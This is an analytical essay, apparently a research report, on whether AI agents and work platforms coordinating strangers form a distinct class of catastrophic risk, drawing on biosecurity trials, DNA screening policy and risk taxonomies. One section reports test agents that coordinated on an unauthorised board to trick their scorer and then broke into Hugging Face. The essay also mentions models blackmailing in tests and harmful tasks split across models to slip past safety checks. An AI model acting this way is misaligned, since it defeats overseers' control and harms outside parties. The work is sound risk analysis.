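The programme also shows that secrecy and safety can conflict. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an outbreak that killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant. The programme's best-known deaths were therefore caused by an accident in the government's own country.

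An insider needs much less help than either of these. In 2001, letters containing a pathogen infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government defence laboratory had sent them, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, his job had already given him premises, materials and skill, so neither a work platform nor a chatbot would have added much.

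### A trial with 153 novices

Of the five requirements, only practical skill has been tested in a large experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The novices received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The researchers used models without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

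Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the means they already had. Here the comparison is with the internet, and by the main measure there was no uplift. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But so few people succeeded that the comparison is very weak. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, explains that the probability of completing all the core tasks is the product of the probabilities for each, which is why it was so low. An attacker would also have to complete a series of tasks, which lowers their chance of success in the same way.

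People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The model gives a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI could have lowered that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, which is another reason for caution.

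Taken at face value, a 1.4-fold uplift in skill alone would raise the attacker's probability of meeting that requirement from 0.3 to 0.42, and his chance of meeting all five from 0.0024 to 0.0034. The trial can't show how AI affects the other four requirements, because it provided the laboratory and the materials, and the novices did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project.

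Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a different result. They predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would complete the core tasks, partly because models had done very well in written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, since skills like keeping a dish free of contamination are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

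### Why the trial is already out of date

The novices used models from mid-2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every four months, it grew sixteenfold between the end of the trial and December 2026. But a model's ability to write longer programs does not by itself improve its user's manual skill.

How much newer models would help depends on why the old ones helped so little. If the obstacle was manual skill, better advice would make only a modest difference. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could correct that. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. However, those who used the models most did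 no better on the one task the researchers could analyse. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would help to settle this, but there does not seem to be such a repeat.

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic went further and judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

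An attacker with many resources gains more from the same uplift than a beginner. Suppose a well-equipped group has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of the other four requirements, and AI raises its probability for skill from 0.3 to 0.42. Its chance of meeting all five rises by about 8 percentage points, from about 20 per cent to about 28 per cent. For the attacker who started with a 0.3 chance of meeting each requirement, the increase is about a tenth of a percentage point. A trial with novices could therefore find almost no effect even if the danger from capable groups had grown considerably.

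Anthropic's judgment is still weaker evidence than a trial. A company can test whether a model answers expert questions well, but it can't watch a hostile group use the answers. It has reasons to overstate the risk, because a warning makes its product sound powerful, and to understate it, because crossing a threshold would oblige it to do more. The judgment also describes the model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

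### No measurement of groups

The claim about collective human-machine intelligence needs evidence about groups, but no published study seems to measure whether coordinated groups of people and AI agents can do this kind of work better than the same people could without the agents. Hong and colleagues studied the closest subject, but they wanted to test what one person could do alone, so they blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not ask questions there. *The Cybernetic Teammate* compared individuals and pairs, with and without AI, but the task was designing consumer products. The work offered on RentAHuman was errands, and most of the places went unfilled.

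One experiment did combine a model, machines and people in a biological project. In 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40 per cent, from 698 to 422 dollars per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The experiment is good evidence that such a system can quickly improve a known process when it belongs to a legitimate company, everyone knows the goal, and each result comes back as a number. Strangers working in different places for a secret buyer would have none of these advantages.

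The idea that platforms and agents raise all five probabilities together is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is almost no direct evidence for or against it. Researchers could test it with harmless tasks. They could give some groups an AI coordinator and others a human one, tell only half the participants the purpose of the project, and count how many groups finished and how many of the other participants worked out the purpose.

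### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

Laboratories could cause a pandemic by accident, without any hidden purpose. Ten honest, public-spirited laboratories might each be able to do the same experiment, which could reveal how a disease spreads but could also create a worse one. Each would go ahead only if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But one laboratory is enough to create the pathogen, so the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them.

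Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose the experiment's true value to the world is −1, so nobody should do it. Each laboratory estimates the value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory will wrongly conclude that the value is positive about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five laboratories and 82 per cent with ten, although no laboratory has become more reckless.

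Sharing information almost solves the problem in this example. If the ten laboratories averaged their estimates and all followed the average, their errors would largely cancel, and they would go ahead less than one time in a thousand. This assumes their errors are unrelated, but scientists in one field tend to read the same papers and share the same hopes. Giving every laboratory a veto would be worse than averaging when an experiment is worth doing. If the true value were +1, the chance that all ten would approve would be only 18 per cent, because the most pessimistic laboratory would decide for everyone.

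Real laboratories also gain from going ahead, since the first to publish gets the credit and a better chance of the next grant, while most of the people who would suffer from an escape had no part in the work. Suppose that this private gain is worth 0.5 on the same scale. Each laboratory now goes ahead about 31 per cent of the time, and with ten of them the chance that at least one does so is over 97 per cent. Averaging their estimates reduces this to about 6 per cent. Some risk remains because the laboratories now want to do some experiments that they correctly believe to be harmful. Competition adds to the risk, because a team that spends six months reviewing an experiment's dangers may lose the discovery to one that doesn't.

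Small risks also add up across laboratories, which is hard to see from inside any one of them. In an invented example, if a hundred laboratories each had a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 63 per cent, though each laboratory could truthfully be called very safe. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an article in the medical journal BMJ, leaks from laboratories have not been uncommon. The great majority of known leaks infected few people, so they are weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic.

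Funders can change these incentives. In July 2026, the US government issued a new policy on high-risk research in the life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles: some research is too risky to pursue at all, the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting them. Holding institutions accountable shifts some of the consequences back to the people who make the decision. But one country's funding rules may not affect the most optimistic laboratory if it is abroad or privately funded.

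Collective human-machine intelligence could make accidents more likely by making experiments cheaper, so that more teams can attempt the risky ones. But it could also help laboratories compare their estimates before anyone starts. Nobody has measured either effect. Neither the curse nor any of the leaks so far required AI.

### Rules for ordering DNA

Both an attacker and a careless laboratory may need DNA made to order, and the companies that make it are well placed to stop them. A company can screen each order by comparing it with sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If an order looks worrying, the company checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill it. Hayek's manufacturer could sell tin without asking what the buyer wanted it for, but a DNA company that screens its orders has to ask about a worrying one, however much the customer offers to pay.

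DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the early 2000s, when an experiment drew attention to the possible misuse of synthetic DNA and private groups then developed screening software. The US government made screening a condition of its life sciences funding in April 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

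The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software verified by NIST, a federal standards agency. The rules also cover machines that make DNA in a laboratory, which must generally refuse any job that a verified screener has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation may count against the whole institution.

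These rules are considerably stronger than the old ones, under which companies largely vouched for themselves. But they depend on federal funding, so they do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers screen all their customers anyway. A future government could weaken or strengthen the policy without Congress. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend the duty to the whole market. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills early in the next Congress.

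DNA suppliers that screen their orders have a commercial reason to want regulation, because a competitor that skips the checks may win the sale. Gammack, who heads such a company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The ten firms had the same problem, and a law that covers everyone solves it in the same way. An open letter in June 2026 asked Congress for such a law. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), DNA manufacturers signed it alongside Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

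Outside the United States, the European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American campaign group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also examines initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to follow them to sell in the United States. This would require a rule that covers the whole American market, and the November policy does not cover all of it.

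*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while ordinary researchers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers would let an order through. Screening can then deter them even before every supplier does it, because any attempt might be reported to the police.

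Screening lowers the probability of getting restricted materials, one of the five requirements. If it cut that probability from 0.3 to 0.03, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall tenfold. That would more than offset a tool that doubled the probabilities of meeting three other requirements, which would raise his overall chance eightfold. Screening would not stop an insider who already had the materials, and it would do little to stop a well-run laboratory with a legitimate reason to order them.

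### Collective intelligence in defence

The systems that could help attackers can also help defenders, though people who study the danger tend to write about attackers. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that how AI can expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats.

Shared surveillance is the clearest case. Laboratories in more than a hundred countries already exchange influenza samples and data through a network run by the World Health Organization, and none of them could see the global pattern alone. Finding an outbreak early helps a great deal because infections grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, detecting a disease fifteen days sooner means facing one eighth as many cases. This is true whether the disease came from an animal, an accident or an attack.

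Vaccines also depend on strangers building on one another's work. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, a volunteer received the first trial dose of a vaccine about two months later, and regulators approved several vaccines by the end of the year. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. Software and shared data helped, but so did decades of earlier research and governments that paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

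Yang and Sandberg argue that better collective intelligence would help people prevent catastrophes, respond to them and recover from them. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines the estimates of many volunteers, did well compared with both experts and the public in predicting the course of COVID-19. They also point to small groups of specialists who keep warning about a neglected danger until others take it seriously, as happened with lead pollution and the ozone layer. A system that only averaged everyone's opinions might drown out such people. Even a correct forecast saves lives only if governments act on it, and several acted slowly in 2020.

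Whether the defensive benefits outweigh the added danger depends heavily on how many people the worst attack could kill. Suppose that natural pandemics have a 2 per cent chance each year and kill 10 million people, while engineered ones have a 0.1 per cent chance and kill 50 million. The expected toll is 250,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that collective human-machine intelligence doubles the chance of an engineered pandemic but cuts deaths in every pandemic by a quarter. The expected toll falls to 225,000, so the world is safer. But if an engineered pandemic would kill 500 million people, the same changes raise the expected toll from 700,000 to 900,000. If it would kill 100 million, they leave the expected toll unchanged.

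These figures are also invented. They probably overstate the benefits of defence, because they assume that better surveillance and vaccines work as well against an engineered pathogen, whose maker might try to defeat them, as against a natural one. However, nobody has shown that work platforms and AI agents would double the chance of an attack, while some of the defensive benefits have already saved lives.

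## Whether this is a separate class of risk

If work platforms and AI agents did make an attack more likely, calling this a separate class of risk would not change the danger, but it could affect who studies it. Governments, funders and AI companies divide their work by class of risk. One team studies misuse, another studies systems that escape control, and a danger that fits neither category may have no team. But adding a class may also lead analysts to count the same deaths twice. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is 0.1 per cent, and half of the attackers would use hired strangers. An analyst who lists misuse at 0.1 per cent and collective human-machine intelligence at 0.05 per cent, then adds them, would get 0.15 per cent and overstate the risk by half.

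### Three tests

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition apart, on the grounds that they need not share causes or safeguards. With one addition, that gives a reasonable standard. A danger deserves a class of its own if

1. it has a cause that the other classes lack,
2. it would remain if people solved the others, and
3. it needs different remedies.

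A danger can pass some of these tests and fail the rest. The Great Fire of London in 1666 began in a bakery and destroyed about 13,000 houses, largely because they were made of wood and stood close together. Crowded wooden housing had its own causes, expensive land and weak building rules, and its own remedy, since Parliament soon required new houses to be built of brick or stone. But very little would have burned if nobody had ever started a fire, by accident or on purpose. The crowding made other dangers worse but was hardly a danger by itself, and collective human-machine intelligence may be similar.

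### Misuse, accident and structure

People who worried about AI used to divide its risks mostly into misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressure that hiring better engineers would not have removed. They feared that a jerky ride would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

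Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a structural perspective as well. Structural risk arises from incentives and relations among many actors, without any single one being at fault. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the risk would be about the same if one person had behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

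This question has two answers when a buyer hires strangers to prepare an attack. Stopping the buyer stops his attack, so the danger looks like misuse. But if 200 people would try the same thing once it became cheap enough, arresting one of them lowers the total risk by half a per cent, while making such hiring harder lowers the risk from all 200. The danger could therefore be correctly described as either misuse or a structural risk. The claims about underpayment and competition fit the structural description more easily, because replacing one employer or one firm would change little.

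The overlap is a known weakness of the scheme. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that likens structural risk to Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, accepts that some structural risks are also accidents or misuse. One could reserve the term for cases where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague.

People also disagree about whether these words imply that someone is to blame. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on another online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" suggests much more strongly that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be too lenient on a work platform that never looks at its tasks, because the platform intends no harm but could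 have checked them.

### Systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a large-scale risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The definition would therefore exclude a platform that joined thousands of human workers with simple software, but might include one that did the same job using a powerful model.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition and reviews the academic literature on such risks. It sorts the dangers described in 86 documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. The claim about collective human-machine intelligence spans at least three of these: labour exploitation comes under "economy", the concentration of wealth and influence under "power", and biological weapons under "warfare". The closest single match is an earlier author's warning, cited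 in the paper, of "runaway hyper-capitalism", in which companies run largely by AI compete beyond human control.

The review also lists 50 sources of risk, including unclear responsibility and the cumulative effect of many small practices. Splitting a job among strangers is more like these sources than like any of the 13 categories, because it could lead to several different harms. But the review describes what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible, so including a danger in the taxonomy isn't evidence that it is real.

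The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into the broader categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological weapons under malicious use and effects on jobs under systemic risks. This separates the claim about catastrophe from the claims about work, which is sensible because they rest on separate evidence.

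### Multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating collectives as a separate subject. It argues that a group of AI agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Agents that faithfully serve different people may still come into conflict, small errors may build up as they pass from one agent to another, and a group may be able to do things that no member can. For example, someone could break a harmful task into steps and give each step to a different model that seemed safe when tested alone.

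"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts failures by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave. Agents that share a goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), and so may agents with different goals (conflict). Agents that are supposed to compete, as in a market, may work together instead (collusion).

The claim about directing strangers fits none of these well. The workers coordinate successfully, and they aren't colluding, because people can't conspire to do something they don't know they are helping with. The arrangement does what the buyer wants, and the harm falls on others. Hammond and colleagues discuss a similar problem among their seven risk factors, in which attackers combine agents with different abilities. But they are writing about AI agents, and a platform may employ mostly people.

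All of these schemes have categories for parts of the claim, but none has a category for the whole. This doesn't show that the claim is empty, since the schemes were designed for other purposes, but anyone who proposes a new class has to show why one is needed.

### Is capitalism already a misaligned AI?

If markets and AI go wrong for the same reason, a system that combines them may not have a separate cause of failure. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang described the similarity in a 2017 BuzzFeed article. He argued that people in Silicon Valley fear a superintelligent machine that will pursue its goal regardless of the consequences because their own companies already behave that way, and that they had made "a devil in their own image". In his view, both the companies and the imagined machine lack insight, the ability to notice that one has gone too far in pursuing a goal.

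Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted much of the comparison between AI and capitalism. The people in a social media company know that friendships matter, but the company earns nothing by acting on that knowledge. But he rejected the step from "AI would resemble capitalism" to "the fear of AI is really about capitalism". Fusion power plants would work like stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also disputed the history, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the argument for fearing AI before Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up. Even if the tycoons had come first, he argued, it wouldn't matter, just as scandals in Hollywood aren't evidence about the climate even though many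 film stars warn about global warming.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was attacking capitalism and used AI mainly as an illustration. On that reading, most of Chiang's argument still holds. One reader added that the two dangers are connected, since the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI are pursuing money. Another objected that every economic system rewards some behaviour that nobody wants, so the problem is wider than capitalism.

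Alexander was right that two things can be alike and both be dangerous. But the likeness between markets and machines also limits what the comparison with money can establish. If both do harm by optimizing for a measurable target and nothing else, then joining them adds speed and scale to an old cause of harm, which is not enough to make a new class of risk.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, offer a reason for the likeness. Language models learn from records of human dealings, including contracts, wage bargains, ultimatums and threats. They argue that a model that uses blackmail in a test is repeating what people have often done when they held all the power. They think the main danger of advanced AI is that it amplifies human power and conflict by removing the delays that used to limit both. This is close to the claim about collective human-machine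 intelligence, though they argue for it from theory and do not measure it.

They also go too far in treating blackmail as different from ordinary market deals only in degree. Wertheimer's stranded motorist still gained from the tow, while a blackmailer's victim would have been better off without the blackmailer. A rule against threats therefore targets a harm that a rule about prices doesn't.

### Whether surviving markets is reassuring

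*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* argues that AI's likeness to markets is a reason for calm. People fear AI because it might have four properties that markets already have. Markets produce far more than unorganised people could, they grow exponentially, they are hard to steer, and nobody fully understands them. (Its example is the pencil, which no one person knows how to make from scratch.) Humanity has lived with markets for centuries, so the paper concludes that these four properties together can't be enough to threaten human existence.

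This is logically correct, but surviving for 300 years is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have about a 74 per cent chance of surviving 300 years. Humanity's survival also doesn't rule out great harm to many people. The Atlantic slave trade was a market that worked efficiently for its customers, and its traders put about 12.5 million Africans on slave ships.

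The essay also sets a low standard for superintelligence, since it only requires doing better than unorganised people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, and discusses a large collective of AI agents as one of four routes to it. Markets passed the essay's standard long ago, but a collective that outperformed whole companies and governments would be new, and we could learn little about it from past experience.

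Speed is another difference. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 78 years to become ten times larger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, has grown about tenfold every year. Computing power isn't the same as output, and the trend may not last. Still, laws and customs had generations to adapt to markets, and they may have much less time to adapt to AI.

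The most important difference, and the one behind gradual disempowerment, is that markets have so far needed people. This need protected people in two ways. A market that stopped producing food would have lost its workers within weeks, and most workers had to be willing to work. Slavery shows that the second protection could fail completely for the people who needed it most, but even slave owners had to feed the people they enslaved. If programs replaced people throughout a chain of production, both protections would disappear while the four properties remained.

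The record of markets is therefore more reassuring the more people remain in the system. It is fairly good evidence about a crowdwork platform, whose workers are human, like a factory's, although they know less about what they are making. It is poor evidence about a chain made up almost entirely of AI agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

The argument so far depends on the system as a whole having no goals. An incident in July 2026 makes that assumption less safe for collectives of AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents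 apart, and later said that they had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Much of this comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The report is the best outside account available, though six days is a short time to understand 1,200 agents.

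One can describe what happened as 1,200 agents each doing something bad, or as one large agent doing it with 1,200 parts. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a way to choose. A group is a collective agent if treating it as a single rational agent with a goal successfully predicts what it does. In their main version, a strategy *s* is rational in circumstances *c* if no other strategy gives a higher value of

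E[*U* | *s*, *c*]

which is the expected utility, or how well the goal *U* is met on average. An agent has to choose such a strategy in all circumstances. This would make even a brick an agent, if its goal were one that every outcome satisfied equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add that a non-trivial agent must behave differently when its circumstances change.

They use a common design for learning programs to show that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. The two together behave as if they were trying to get the most reward, though neither part is.

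Some of what TechCentral.ie reports suggests a collective agent. The agents shared what they found and coordinated several projects to trick the program that was scoring them. Someone who assumed that the group wanted a high score would probably have predicted its behaviour better than someone who studied one agent at a time. But about 500 agents, two fifths of the group, used the board without joining the attack, whereas the parts of a single agent usually act together. Agents trained in the same way may also behave alike without any common plan.

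Telling a collective agent from a crowd would require changing the circumstances. If investigators had blocked one project in a copy of the test, a collective agent would have moved its members to another, while members of a crowd would have kept trying or stopped one by one. No such experiment on this incident appears to be public. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used statistical measures to look for similar coordination in experiments with language models. It found that prompting the agents to think about one another's minds moved groups from disorder towards stable pursuit of a shared goal, but it acknowledges that more work is needed to establish when this happens.

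Hammond and colleagues distinguish a group that gains new abilities from one that gains new goals. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of new abilities than of new goals, because the agents probably wanted high scores before they exchanged any messages, and the board gave them a way to pool their work. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The incident is a serious candidate, because for a few days it was more useful to think of the group as one agent than as a non-agentic system like a traffic jam.

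This doesn't extend to markets or crowdwork. The agents in the incident could talk to each other about a common aim, as members of a gang can, and no money changed hands. Crowdworkers usually can't talk to each other, and traders in a market have opposing aims.

The incident also counts against treating this as a separate class of risk. A collective that pursues a goal nobody authorized is a misaligned AI with many parts, and the existing class for systems that escape control covers it. So the more a collective resembles an agent, the weaker the case that it poses a new kind of danger. The claim that the system is dangerous although it has no goals has to rest on other examples.

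### What limits on money have achieved

If the danger resembles that of money, the rules that limit money are the obvious place to look for remedies. Banks in most countries must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. American banks must also report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and it is a crime to split a sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report.

The results have been disappointing, even allowing for the limits of the data. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about 1.6 trillion dollars in 2009, and that the authorities seized less than 1 per cent of such money, probably about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is old and rough, and it doesn't measure how much crime the rules prevented, since someone who gives up a plan for fear that his bank will detect it leaves nothing to seize.

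Identity checks fail partly because many of the people responsible for them don't carry them out. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2012) by posing as customers and sending more than 7,000 emails, across 182 countries, to firms that set up companies for other people. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification.

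Even perfect checks might miss the worst cases, because a catastrophe can cost little to cause. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars to carry out, according to the official American inquiry. The hijackers opened bank accounts in their own names and their payments looked ordinary, so their banks had no way of knowing what they planned.

Bans on particular sales work well in some markets and badly in others. Illegal drugs are available in almost every large city because many people can produce them and millions want them. Weapons-grade uranium is far harder to buy because only a few governments make it and they guard it closely. Synthetic DNA is somewhere in between, which is why screening orders to the companies that make it is promising. Being unable to buy one essential item may matter more to an attacker than all the checks on his money.

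### Proposals for human-machine systems

Most proposals for human-machine systems have a close relative among the rules for money.

| Limit on money | Nearest proposal for human-machine systems | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banks identify their customers. | Every agent has an ID that leads to a responsible person. | A name doesn't reveal a purpose. |
| Banks report suspicious payments. | Platforms keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and compare them. | Honest users lose privacy. |
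| Laws ban certain sales. | Platforms ban certain tasks, and models refuse them. | Sellers outside the rules ignore them. |
| Exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. | Operators pause agents whose behaviour leaves set limits. | A halt can't undo some kinds of harm. |

Hammond and colleagues favour agent IDs partly because they would let agents build up a reputation, as sellers do in online marketplaces. IDs would also fill an obvious gap at RentAHuman, which labelled the posters of all its automated job offers as human. But an ID attached only to a program would achieve little, since its owner could delete the program and start another. The ID has to identify a person or a company, which gives it the same limits as a bank account.

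Liability is harder to assign when agents cause harm than when people do. Hammond and colleagues explain that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, the law may hold nobody responsible. When several agents contribute, courts also have to divide the blame. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help. If three companies' agents together cause 9 million dollars of damage and two of the companies are bankrupt, the victim can collect all 9 million from the third. This would not work for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

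A more unusual idea is to keep the agents' market apart from the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) discusses "sandbox" economies in which agents trade with one another, and considers how easily money and goods should pass between these and the human economy. For example, agents might trade in credits that they could exchange for dollars only with a person's approval. A crash among the agents would then be less likely to spread, and an agent could not quietly hire people. But the charity that wanted to map 4,000 shops would have to approve thousands of payments or give up much of the convenience of using agents. A buyer with bad intentions could also avoid the barrier by hiring people himself.

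Only one of these remedies, comparing records across platforms, seems specific to the danger of directing strangers. A buyer can spread the parts of a harmful project over several platforms, so somebody would have to look for the connections, much as a bank looks for a large deposit that a customer has split into small ones. Split tasks are harder to recognise, though, because they can't be added up the way deposits can. Nobody seems to have tested whether a program could recognise them reliably. A program that could would also be able to find workers organising a union, so it would need strict limits.

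The risk therefore counts as separate by the test of whether it needs different remedies, but only narrowly. Most of the measures that would help are already used against misuse or to regulate markets and work.

### Misuse plus market failure

A sceptic can go further and argue that a separate class would only relabel dangers that people already know how to study. If a buyer hires strangers to help with mass murder, that is misuse. If he underpays them, the cause is monopsony power. A trader who sabotages an airport's thermometer is committing fraud, and a firm that drops a safeguard because most of the damage falls on others is creating an externality. If nobody wanted to do harm, every firm paid for the damage it caused, and workers could easily find other buyers, it would be hard to name a disaster that collective human-machine intelligence would still cause, unless the agents themselves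 were misaligned, which is another existing class of risk.

A defender can answer that "misuse" and "externality" describe who is at fault and who bears the harm, but not why the harm became possible. Suppose that 100 people in the world want to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If cheap, obedient and ignorant help raises that chance to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk rises because fewer people have to know about a plan and agree to it, even though there are no more would-be killers than before and no market has become less competitive. Neither label covers that change. The defender can add that "externality" is too broad to settle the question. Harm from a misaligned AI to people who never bought it would also be an externality, and hardly anyone takes that as a reason to drop misalignment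 as a separate class of risk.

The defender has shown that the claim identifies a real cause. But telephones, cars and the internet also made it easier for bad people to organise, and nobody treats each of them as a separate class of risk. The breadth of the term "externality" doesn't help the claim pass the remaining test either. A misaligned AI could do great harm in a world without murderers or badly designed markets, because its makers did not understand it. Very little of the danger from directing strangers would remain in such a world. Several honest buyers might still commission individually harmless pieces of work that turned out to be dangerous together, but such cases would be rare, and good examples are lacking.

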